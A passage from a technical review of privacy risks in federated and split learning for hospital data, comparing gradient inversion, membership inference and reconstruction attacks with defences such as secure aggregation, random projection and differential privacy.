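*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Valadi and colleagues, 2025) compared the main families of attack by experiment and also found them much more limited in realistic settings than the first demonstrations implied. Attacks have improved, however, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists some that target large batches, combine several rounds or target text. An honest-but-curious server is unlikely to recover scans from a hospital that trains a large modern network on full-size images and makes a full pass over its data before each update. A hospital using small networks, tiny batches or other kinds of data would need to run its own test.

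### Tables, clinical text and membership

Research on gradient inversion has focused on images, where the attacks have worked best, but many hospital models use tabular data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tabular records to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information and that an attack, though difficult, could reconstruct another participant's data. It did not report a successful attack. The providers did not extend the project.

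How much the server can recover from tabular data depends a good deal on when the hospital sends its update. If a Vanderbilt hospital sent one after every patient, the server could recover each record by division, but if it sent one after a full pass over 5,257 records, most divisions would return averages over thousands of patients, which are nearly useless for singling out any one patient.

Text is more exposed than large images. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for healthcare and report that a single update from a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can reveal substantial portions of the training text. The attention layers, which relate the words of a passage to one another, are especially prone to this.

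The success rate of membership inference varies widely between models. The usual measure is the probability that the attacker scores a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Aroua and colleagues cite one study with a result near 0.9 for small language models fine-tuned on a narrow collection, and another with results near 0.5 for large models trained on broad data. They expect medical models to be closer to the first case, because hospitals often fine-tune on small collections of similar records.

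*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a simple membership test for biomedical measurements. Several institutions jointly find a few patterns of gene activity that their donors share. The attacker takes a person's measurements and calculates how much of them the shared patterns leave unexplained. This remainder tends to be smaller for people whose data helped to fit the patterns, so a small remainder suggests that the person was a donor. The researchers ran the test on 30 balanced splits of donors and non-donors, using both each site's patterns and the merged patterns.

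### A server that breaks the protocol

A malicious server can deliberately create outputs that isolate single patients. It can add a wide fully connected layer to the model and choose the weights so that each output is positive for about one patient in 100. In a batch of 100 patients, each output then has a 37% chance of being positive for exactly one of them. If the outputs respond independently, 1,000 of them would isolate more than 95 of the 100 patients, and the server could recover their records by division. The large batches that defeat gradient matching offer little protection against this attack.

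Membership inference also becomes much easier when the server is dishonest. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022) describes an attack that always correctly determines whether a record is in a client's dataset if the client trains on the whole dataset. If the client trains on random samples, the server can repeat the query until at least one sample has probably included the record. The paper includes no tests of the attack against added noise and does not cover ways to detect it.

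Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that clients can detect this kind of tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients, so these attacks matter most to hospitals that automatically run whatever they receive without checking it.

### How much the sum reveals

The usual reply is that secure aggregation solves the problem, since the server sees only the sum of the updates. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, asked how much that sum still reveals about one client. The other clients' updates act as noise. If each update varies by about the same amount, then a client's own update is the signal, and the noise is $N-1$ times as strong, where $N$ is the number of clients. For normally distributed values, the information that gets through per dimension is

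$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right)$$

Real gradients are not exactly normal, so the full bound for one round has a correction that shrinks as the batch size $B$ grows:

$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which they vary. This number cannot exceed the number of parameters and may be far smaller. Leakage is therefore proportional to $d^*$ and roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients. Adding redundant parameters doesn't increase $d^*$, so it is closer to the intrinsic dimension of a dataset than to Li and colleagues' count.

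The bound grows with each round, and clients who collude with the server or drop out no longer count towards $N$. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the clients' data come from the same distribution, that each client takes a single step per round, and that the loss is smooth. Smoothness excludes networks with simple thresholds or max-pooling, such as the Vanderbilt network.

Elkordy and colleagues estimated the actual leakage for 2 to 50 clients on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. With more than 20 clients, one round revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of 32 photographs. They estimated that one photograph contains 1,403 bits of information, so 5% of the batch is about 2,245 bits, more than one photograph's worth. When clients made a full pass over their 1,000 photographs before sending an update, the share fell below 0.1%, or less than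 one photograph's worth per round.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that the bound describes average leakage and gives no guarantee for the worst case. Suppose only one of five hospitals has patients with a rare diagnosis. The other four send zeros for the weights attached to that diagnosis, so the sum for those weights is the one hospital's own update.

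### Telling two updates apart

In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) test secure aggregation more strictly. The server knows two updates that a client might have sent, such as a hospital's update with and without a particular patient's data, and has to tell from the sum of the clients' updates which one was sent. Many papers had assumed that secure aggregation gives strong privacy in a single round, but Ngo and colleagues found that one update is difficult to hide among others when updates have many dimensions. They conclude that federated learning needs further protection, such as added noise.

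A server that sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates may still be able to work out which of two possible updates one hospital sent, because small differences across many weights add up. Suppose the two updates differ at each weight by 1% of the standard deviation of the other hospitals' total. A single weight is then almost useless to the server. But if the variation is independent across the Vanderbilt network's 186,049 weights, the combined difference is 0.01 × √186,049, or about 4.3 standard deviations, and the server would choose correctly 98% of the time. In real networks the weights vary together, so the server would do less well.

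The table gives both calculations for different numbers of clients. The middle column uses the second term of Elkordy and colleagues' bound for the worst case, in which all 186,049 directions are independent. The last column keeps the same two updates and changes only the number of other clients. Both calculations are illustrations, since the Vanderbilt network doesn't meet the bound's conditions.

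| Clients | Upper limit on leakage per round | Server picks the right update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93,000 bits | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 30,000 bits | 98% |
| 20 | 6,900 bits | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 bits | 50.2% |

Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution almost completely when a million phones take part. With only five hospitals, the limit on what the server can learn is too high to rule out much, since 168 bits can be enough to encode a whole record. The server may learn less than the 30,000 bits about a hospital's patients that the limit allows, but a small consortium would have to establish this by testing, because the mathematics provides almost no assurance.

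### What five hospitals can do

Hospitals that use secure aggregation should all take part in every round. If hospitals A, B and C contribute to one round and only A and B to the next, the server can subtract the second sum from the first to roughly estimate C's update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) develops this into an attack that infers facts about individual clients from the sums alone. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), from a consortium of pharmaceutical companies, notes that when everyone joins every round, an attacker can still detect that someone used a given record but can't tell who. This protects a company's secrets better than a patient's, because in a study of people with a rare disease, detecting a patient's record can reveal their diagnosis regardless of which hospital treated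 them.

Fewer rounds also reduce total leakage. In Elkordy and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, clients that made a full pass over their data before each update reached 85% accuracy with about half the total leakage of clients that sent an update after every batch. However, more local passes raise the leakage of each round, so a consortium would have to balance the number of rounds against the leakage in each.

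Neither measure stops a malicious server. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can get round secure aggregation, however many clients take part, by sending them different models. The target receives a working model, and everyone else receives a version in which the inputs to one layer's ReLU units are always negative. The other clients then return zero gradients for that layer, so the total is the target's gradient. Five hospitals can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they receive, which would be difficult for a million phones. The comparison won't detect a harmful layer that the server sends to every hospital. If a unit in that layer activates for only one patient in the whole consortium, the summed gradients still reveal that patient's record.

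Some biomedical projects accept the remaining risk and test for it. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated system for analysing gene activity, uses secure aggregation without added noise, because strong noise can degrade results when the data have many dimensions. Instead, *FPLIER* looked for conditions that appeared safe in experiments. This is reasonable for a small consortium, but the conclusions apply only to the attacks tested.

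### Sending only the answers

Hospitals can also send much less than an update. The Lamarr Institute's *Little Is Enough*, by the computer scientist Michael Kamp, describes federated co-training, a protocol he developed with colleagues. Each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data, uses it to label a public set of images, and sends only these labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", to a server. The server returns the majority label for each image, and the hospitals use the newly labelled images in further training.

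A hospital that sends a yes-or-no label for each of 10,000 public images would send 10,000 bits per round, since each label is one bit. An update to the Vanderbilt network would take almost six million bits at 32 bits per value. The dimension count per patient is no longer very informative, because the number of labels depends on the number of public images, not the number of patients. Hospitals can also use different kinds of model, including decision trees that doctors can inspect.

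Kamp and colleagues tested the method with five clients on pneumonia images and brain MRI scans. Accuracy was close to that of federated averaging, and membership inference did little better than guessing. Federated averaging and a method in which clients send probabilities instead of definite labels were both more vulnerable. The results are encouraging for a consortium of this size, but attack success near 50% is only an average. The 10,000 bits could also encode dozens of sparse records, so the protection comes from how little one patient changes the labels. Kamp lists as an open question the theoretical limits on leakage when hospitals' data differ greatly.

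The method also needs a public dataset that resembles the hospitals' own. Such a dataset is easy to find for chest X-rays, but there may be no public images to label for a rare cancer, and an oncology practice with a few valuable cases would have little to gain from the exchange.

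## What can be recovered from smashed data

In split learning, the server receives a separate list of numbers for each patient, so it doesn't have to separate one patient's data from a batch or a sum, as an attacker on federated learning does. Its main obstacle is that it doesn't have the client's layers. Researchers have found several ways round this, and on small photographs a server that follows the protocol can recover recognisable images when the cut is shallow. Deeper cuts make the recovered images worse. Narrower outputs limit recovery in some designs but hardly at all in others, and there is little evidence from medical data either way.

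### Learning to reverse layers the server can't see

Suppose first that a colluding hospital has given the server the client's layers, $h$. The server can run public images $x$ of the same kind through them and train a decoder $g$, a network that turns smashed data back into images, to minimise

$$\lVert g(h(x)) - x \rVert^2$$

It then applies the decoder to the smashed data it received from patients.

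Without $h$, the server can train a substitute on public images, but a decoder built from the substitute only works if the substitute encodes images much as the client does. The server can make the encodings more similar because it holds the layers that were trained together with the client's. SDAR, an attack published in 2025, does this by freezing the server's layers and training the substitute in front of them until the combination performs the task. It also trains another network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the substitute's outputs from real smashed data, and adjusts the substitute until the discriminator fails. It uses a second discriminator to make the decoded images look realistic. Cihangiroglu and colleagues consider SDAR the best of the attacks that follow the protocol. FORA, from 2024, also trains a substitute on public data, by matching the substitute's features to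 the client's.

Both attacks assume that the attacker has public data resembling the patients' records. Such data are harder to find for a table in one hospital's own format, like Vanderbilt's, than for chest X-rays. However, any other hospital in the project would have records in that format.

UnSplit, from 2022, needs no similar data, only the architecture of the client's layers. In Gupta and Raskar's original protocol the server has this already, because it designs the network. The server starts with a guess at the image, $\hat{x}$, and a guess at the client's weights, $\hat{w}$, and adjusts them in turn to bring the result closer to the smashed data $z$:

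$$\min_{\hat{x},\, \hat{w}} \; \lVert h_{\hat{w}}(\hat{x}) - z \rVert^2$$

Reconstructed data and weights can fit the smashed data and still be wrong. For example, doubling the weights and halving the image leaves the output of a linear layer unchanged. If the layer is fully connected, the server could mix the entries of a record in any reversible way and find weights that undo the mixing, so infinitely many wrong records would fit perfectly. A convolutional layer leaves much less freedom because its filters have few weights, which have to fit every image. UnSplit is therefore more plausible as a threat to scans than to tabular records.

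### Steering the client's training

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) pointed out in *Unleashing the Tiger* that the client updates its layers with whatever gradient the server returns. A malicious server can therefore decide what those layers learn, so it doesn't need to guess what they do. Their feature-space hijacking attack has four steps.

1. The server trains a pilot network on public images, together with a decoder that reverses it.
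2. It trains a discriminator to tell the pilot network's outputs from the client's smashed data.
3. In place of the gradient for the medical task, it sends the client a gradient that makes the smashed data look more like the pilot network's outputs.
4. Once the discriminator can no longer separate the two, the server runs its decoder on the patients' smashed data.

Hijacking makes the client's model imitate the server's, the reverse of SDAR. The server needs a public dataset from the same domain, but it doesn't need to know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. A U-shaped design does not prevent the attack, since the server still supplies the gradient for the client's first layers. Pasquini and colleagues call hiding the client model "security through obscurity". They also found that a malicious client can recover typical examples of another client's records when the server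 is honest.

| Attack | Does the server follow the protocol? | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| SDAR | Yes | Public data like the patients', and its own trained layers |
| FORA | Yes | Public data like the patients' |
| UnSplit | Yes | The architecture of the client's layers |
| Feature-space hijacking | No | Public data like the patients' |

Cihangiroglu and colleagues say that clients can detect a hijacking server by examining the gradients it sends, and cite two methods. They add that SDAR produces reconstructions of about the same quality without any deviation from the protocol for clients to detect. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks on split learning, also note that passive attacks are harder to detect. For a consortium with a reputable server, SDAR is probably the more relevant test.

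### Depth matters more than the number of values

Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran SDAR against a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. At the shallower of two cuts, where the client sends 8,192 values per image, the reconstructions had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.83 (1 is a perfect match). At the deeper cut, with 4,096 values, the score was 0.57. Both cuts send more values than the 3,072 in the original image. The server didn't have the labels in this test, and giving it the labels did not improve the scores, which were then 0.79 and 0.57. A U-shaped design, which keeps the labels from the server, therefore gave the images no extra protection here.

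UnSplit's results on handwritten digits separate the effect of depth from that of width more clearly. The client sent almost the same number of values at both cuts, 1,152 at the shallower one and 1,024 at the deeper one. The outlines of the digits were recognisable at the shallower cut, but most reconstructions at the deeper cut were badly degraded. UnSplit describes the shallower-cut reconstructions as nearly pixel-perfect, but their mean squared error was 0.132, only somewhat lower than the 0.166 for the completely black images that the attack produced in other runs. At the deeper cut the error was 0.177, which is worse than for a black image.

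### A server with a model of what faces look like

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a much better-equipped attacker, a server that knows the client's layers in full. In split inference, clients use a finished model instead of training one. A split learning server with a colluding hospital is in a similar position once training is over.

The server also has a generative model of faces, which it trained on people who are not in the private data. Qiu and colleagues' method, progressive feature optimisation, first searches for the generator's best input, as Bora and colleagues' method does. Next it adjusts the output of the generator's first block, then the second, and so on. The early blocks control the overall look of the face and the later ones the details. A limit on how far each output may move keeps the search from producing images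 that match the smashed data but don't look like faces.

The table gives the structural similarity for a ResNet-18 network cut at three depths. The images are 64 by 64 pixel faces, except in the last row.

| Attack | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older search, without a generative model | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Progressive feature optimisation | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
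| The same, with a generator trained on a different face collection | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| The same, when the server can only query the client's layers | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.393 |
| The same, on everyday objects | 0.362 | 0.256 | 0.162 |

A deep cut protected faces fairly well against the older search, but the generator more than doubled the score at the same cut. A hospital that tests its cut with a weak attack could easily overestimate how well the cut protects its data. The generator also worked on 224-by-224-pixel faces and a much larger network, ResNet-152, where it scored 0.711, 0.658 and 0.560.

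The drop from faces to everyday objects is large. Faces share a layout, which makes them easy to model, while photographs of trucks and frogs have little in common. X-rays of one body part are probably closer to faces, as their low intrinsic dimension suggests, but Qiu and colleagues did not test medical images. The query-only row shows that hiding the client's weights still has some value. The attacker did about a third of a point worse at the two shallower cuts, even though the server could still run as many images as it liked through the client's layers. In ordinary split learning, the server has neither the weights nor this query access.

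In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker on SplitFed both the smashed data and the updates to the client's layers. The attacker reconstructed small photographs completely.

### Heart traces

The best-known health test of split learning used electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020), by Abuadbba and colleagues, describes networks with two or three convolutional layers that sort heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia collection into five classes. The split networks matched the unsplit networks' accuracy of about 98%. But the smashed data still contained significant information about the original signals, according to a survey by Khan and Michalas.

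A shallow cut does little to hide a signal like this, because a convolutional layer computes each output from a short stretch of the trace and keeps the outputs in order. For example, suppose a filter has the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the trace contains a single spike: 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. The layer produces 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the spike is lower and wider but in the same place. Anyone who plotted these outputs on the server would see a smoothed heartbeat, without training a decoder or knowing the weights. Trained filters are less regular than this one, and some would distort the trace beyond recognition, but a layer usually has many filters, and one that preserves the shape is enough to reveal it.

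Encrypting the smashed data avoids the problem. In *Split Ways* (2023), the client encrypts smashed data from ECG signals, and the server trains on it using homomorphic encryption. Because computing on encrypted data is slow, the researchers reduced the network to two convolutional layers and one linear layer. The unsplit version reached a best accuracy of 92.84%. They accepted the loss of accuracy from using fewer layers because they aimed to show that training on encrypted data could work about as well as training on plain data.

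### The 2026 audit of clinical records

Akter, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction*, audited a design much like SplitFed on three public health datasets. For eICU, which Li and colleagues also used, they took a demonstration version and predicted death in hospital. They used MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, to predict hospital stays, and NHANES, a national health survey, to predict whether a person's cholesterol is under control. They simulated clients by dividing eICU by groups of admission diagnoses, MEPS by region and NHANES by survey period. For all three datasets, the client's two layers reduced a record to 32 numbers.

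The researchers tested membership inference by computing the 32 numbers for records inside and outside the training set, then training a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. As a defence, they scaled down any set of 32 numbers whose length as a vector exceeded 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each number.

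| Dataset | Split learning | Hybrid | Hybrid with clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| MEPS | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| NHANES | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that clipping and noise can reduce the leakage they measured, but these figures don't support that. The attacker did no better than guessing before the defence, so there was no leakage to reduce. The fall on eICU from 0.48 to 0.42 is probably due to chance, and it isn't an improvement, because an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.58.

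The low scores are also weak evidence that the smashed data are safe. Training lasted between four and ten rounds, so the networks had little opportunity to memorise individual patients' records. On eICU the models had barely learned the task. Even with pooled data, a model's probability of ranking a patient who died above a survivor was 0.51. A server in split learning also has a more direct membership test than logistic regression. If it has the client's weights from a given step, it can run the target's record through them and look for the same 32 numbers among those the hospital sent at that step. Without noise, the match would be exact. The noise in this study would shift this 32-number vector by a distance of about 0.28, and the vector's maximum length is 1, so the closest match might often still be the right one. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attackers or different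 cuts could change the result, and they did not test reconstruction.

### Distance correlation and NoPeek

Some defences try to train the client's layers to leak less information, which requires a measure of leakage that training can reduce. NoPeek, which some of split learning's developers proposed in 2020, uses distance correlation, which measures whether patients with similar records also have similar smashed data.

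For a batch of patients, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between the records of patients $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between their smashed data. Subtract from each distance the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the overall average, and call the results $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. The distance correlation is

$$\text{dCor}(X,Z) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}}$$

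It lies between 0 and 1, and for a whole population it is 0 only if the smashed data are independent of the records. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also picks up curved relationships, and it can compare lists of different lengths. NoPeek adds it to the training loss with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, \text{dCor}(X,Z)$$

NoPeek did better than two other defences when Qiu and colleagues attacked all three at the shallow cut. It lowered the structural similarity of the reconstructed faces from 0.945 to 0.785, compared with 0.922 for DISCO and 0.929 for a method based on Siamese networks. However, a face reconstructed at 0.785 is likely to remain recognisable, even though NoPeek was already placing a heavy weight on the distance correlation.

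A useful representation has to carry some information about the patient, so its distance correlation can't be 0, and a low value above 0 guarantees very little. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them with diabetes, and sends a 1 for one diabetic patient and a 0 for everyone else. For yes-or-no values, distance correlation equals the size of the ordinary correlation, which here is 0.03 between the value sent and the diagnosis. Yet a server operator who knows this rule can infer that patient's diagnosis with certainty. Distance correlation averages over pairs of patients, so it doesn't limit how much is revealed about any one of them. It also doesn't limit how accurate an attack can be, because the formula doesn't include an attacker.

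### Fisher information and the smallest possible error

Fisher information does lead to a limit on accuracy. It measures how sharply the smashed data respond to small changes in the record, compared with the noise. Suppose the client sends $z = h(x)$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which each output changes with each of the record's $p$ values. The Fisher information is then

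$$\mathcal{I}(x) = \frac{J^{\top} J}{\sigma^2}$$

By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, any unbiased attack (one whose errors average out to zero) has an average squared error per value of at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{p}{\operatorname{tr}\,\mathcal{I}(x)} = \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{\lVert J \rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the rates in the table.

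If a hospital sends half of a patient's age plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, the value sent changes by 0.5 for each year of age. The lower bound on the attacker's mean squared error is then 4 / 0.25 = 16, so the typical error is at least four years. If the hospital sends the value on 50 passes with fresh noise each time, the information adds up and the bound falls to 16 / 50 = 0.32, or a typical error of at least about seven months.

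A consortium could calculate this smallest possible error for its own network before training, and the limit holds against unbiased attacks, including ones not yet invented. But it gives no guarantee for ordinary split learning, which adds no noise, because the limit is 0 when $\sigma = 0$.

The bound's restriction to unbiased attacks is a serious limitation, because good attacks are biased. An attacker who knows that everyone on a ward is between 70 and 75 can ignore the hospital's message, guess 72.5 and never be wrong by more than two and a half years. For the Vanderbilt network, with 64 outputs and 2,808 inputs, no unbiased attack on the whole record exists, and the strictest form of the bound gives an infinite error. Compressed sensing is biased because it assumes that most entries in a record are zero, but it can still recover these records when that assumption is right. A Bayesian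 version of the bound covers attackers with prior knowledge, but it requires specifying the distribution of patients' records, which is very hard for scans.

The bound also applies only to the average error across the values in a record, so an attacker could still recover one of them, such as an HIV result, perfectly. A limit on squared error means less for yes-or-no entries, because the attacker can round to 0 or 1. If errors are normally distributed and the typical error is 0.3, rounding gives the right answer about 95% of the time.

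In Wang and colleagues' test, adding enough noise to stop reconstruction lowered accuracy from 51% to 39%. Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026), in *Guarding the Middle*, instead add noise to the raw images and then average the smashed data over groups of clients. In some cases this raised the reconstruction error by up to 50% and lowered structural similarity by up to 40%. The second server, which does the averaging, still receives each client's smashed data, so clients have to trust it instead. Averaging also makes the prediction for one hospital's patient depend on patients elsewhere, which may be less acceptable in clinical use than in benchmark tests.

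### LightSplit and the effect of sending fewer values

LightSplit is the most direct test so far of whether cutting the number of dimensions protects anyone. Cihangiroglu and colleagues draw a table of random numbers once, adjust its columns so that they are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and give the resulting matrix $R$ to every client. If the client's layers produce $z$, with $d$ values, the client sends only the $k$ values of

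$$\tilde{z} = R^{\top} z$$

The server has $R$. In the simplest version, it multiplies the $k$ values by $R$ to get a list of the original length, which is as close to $z$ as those values allow, and then processes that list as it would process $z$. In a second version, a small trained network produces the list instead, but neither version can restore the information that the projection removed.

The table gives the accuracy of the first version on four standard image collections when all clients share the same first layers.

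| Share of values sent | Everyday photographs, 10 types | Everyday photographs, 100 types | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.2% | 59.5% | 91.6% | 98.6% |
| 1/8 | 83.5% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| 1/16 | 82.0% | 51.9% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| 1/32 | 82.0% | 51.3% | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The researchers say in their summary that LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy while sending up to 32 times fewer values. With 32 times fewer values, only the clothing images meet that standard in either version. On the task with 100 types of photograph, the two versions keep 86% and 88% of the original accuracy. Total traffic still falls from 152.6 gigabytes to 4.8 for ResNet-18 with five clients and 100 passes over the data.

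LightSplit was also compared with an ordinary trained compressor, a small layer that learns which combinations of features to keep. This layer sends the same number of values as LightSplit, but training fits those values to the task.

### Separating the projection from the added loss

LightSplit has a second component, an extra term in the training loss that pulls the smashed data of each class towards a common centre. If $S_c$ is the set of records in a batch with label $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the average of their projected data, the term is

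$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WCC}} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde{z}_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The idea comes from dividing what the smashed data reveal about a record into two parts, information about the label $y$ and everything else:

$$I(x;\tilde{z}) = I(y;\tilde{z}) + I(x;\tilde{z} \mid y)$$

The task needs the first part. The added loss is meant to shrink the second part, which lets an attacker distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis. The client computes this loss locally, so it adds no traffic.

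The next table gives the structural similarity of SDAR's reconstructions when the server doesn't have the labels. With no defence, the scores were 0.83 at the shallow cut and 0.57 at the deep one. The weights 0.01 and 0.1 set the strength of the added loss.

| Cut | Values sent | Trained compressor | Projection alone | Projection, loss weight 0.01 | Projection, loss weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
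| Shallow | 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Shallow | 512 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Shallow | 256 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Deep | 512 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deep | 256 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Deep | 128 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Clients that sent 512 values per image scored from 0.09 to 0.69, depending on where they cut the network and how they chose the values. At the shallow cut, the trained compressor gave almost the same protection with 256 values as with 1,024. A compressor trained to keep the most useful features apparently also keeps those that help an attacker.

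The random projection protects the images by itself, and protects them more as the number of values falls. The added loss lowers the score further at the shallow cut with 256 values, from 0.35 to 0.06, but has no useful effect at the deep cut with 128 values. Its effect is also erratic. At the shallow cut with 1,024 values, the stronger setting gave the same score as the projection alone.

Distance correlation would probably not have shown the effect of the projection. A random projection roughly preserves distances, so the distance correlation between records and smashed data should hardly change, yet SDAR's score at the shallow cut fell by more than half.

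The protection is weaker when the attacker has more information. With 128 values at the deep cut and no added loss, a server with the labels reached 0.25, compared with 0.08 without them. To measure the worst case, FORA's developers provide a decoder trained directly on the private images and their smashed data. Against a network that normally sends 16,384 values, it scored 0.94 with no defence, 0.83 when a trained compressor reduced them to 512, and 0.31 when the random projection did so. The stronger added loss lowered the 0.31 to 0.18. These are large reductions, but a score of 0.31 means considerably weaker protection than a hospital would expect from the SDAR figures at the deep cut.

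Tests with the UnSplit attack add little evidence. LightSplit raised the attack's error on handwritten digits by 27% at the shallow cut, but the increase was the same for every width and every strength of the added loss because UnSplit returned a black image each time. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much information a better attack could recover.

The added loss can also reduce accuracy. When each client kept its own first layers instead of sharing them, the stronger setting reduced accuracy on the ten types of photograph to nearly half its original level. On handwritten digits, with the deeper cut and 16 or 32 times fewer values, the network didn't learn at all and was right only about one time in ten.

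Cihangiroglu and colleagues claim no formal privacy guarantee and suggest adding differential privacy where one is necessary. They did not test on medical data or against an attacker with a generative model like Qiu and colleagues' model of faces. They also leave label inference out of scope, although they cite an attack that infers labels by grouping similar smashed data. This omission matters for hospitals because the added loss pulls the smashed data of patients with the same label into tight groups. A hospital that uses a U-shaped design to keep its labels private, and then adds this loss, would be sending the server smashed data already grouped by diagnosis.

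## What differential privacy guarantees, and how it applies to each design

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one patient, whatever method they use and however much they know about everyone else. By contrast, a hospital that tests its smashed data by attacking it learns only how well those particular attacks work. Differential privacy works by adding random noise, and a hospital needs far less noise if it can average over its patients before sending anything than if it has to send a separate message about each one.

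### The definition

Someone who knows the HIV status of every patient but one can work out the last patient's status from an exact count of cases. But if a hospital with 37 cases among 10,000 patients adds a random number, usually between −20 and 20, to the count before publishing it, the published figure would be almost as likely with 36 cases as with 37. The random number typically changes the published share of patients with HIV by about 0.1 percentage points.

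Differential privacy makes "almost as well" exact. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

One record can make any output at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as probable, a factor of 1.65 when epsilon is 0.5, 2.7 when it is 1, and 2,981 when it is 8. Delta allows a small probability of exceeding that limit. It has to be very small, because a hospital that only published each patient's full record with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0. With 10,000 patients and a delta of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would expose one patient on average. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) states that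 meaningful protection against membership inference requires an epsilon of about 1 and a delta no larger than one divided by the number of records.

Neighbouring datasets can be defined as differing by one extra record or by one replaced record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee under the replacement definition as roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon, since replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. Two studies that both report an epsilon of 1 may therefore offer different protection.

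### Clipping and noise

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to every value in a result. The noise must be large enough to hide the most that one record could change the result. This maximum, the sensitivity $\Delta$, is the greatest distance between the results for two neighbours. For an epsilon below 1, a standard deviation of $\sigma\Delta$ is enough, where

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

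With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, $\sigma$ is 9.69. One patient can change the HIV count by 1, so the noise in that example has a standard deviation of about 10 patients.

A gradient has no natural maximum, so the hospital has to impose one. It calculates a separate gradient $g$ for each patient and shortens any that is longer than a chosen limit $C$:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)}$$

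For example, with a limit of 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). This keeps the gradient's direction but reduces its influence. Clipping tends to affect unusual patients most, because a model's largest errors, and so its longest gradients, often come from cases unlike the rest.

For each batch, DP-SGD, the standard training method, calculates a gradient for each patient, clips it, adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise and updates the weights. Ponomareva and colleagues note that calculating individual gradients requires far more computing resources, since most software calculates only the batch total.

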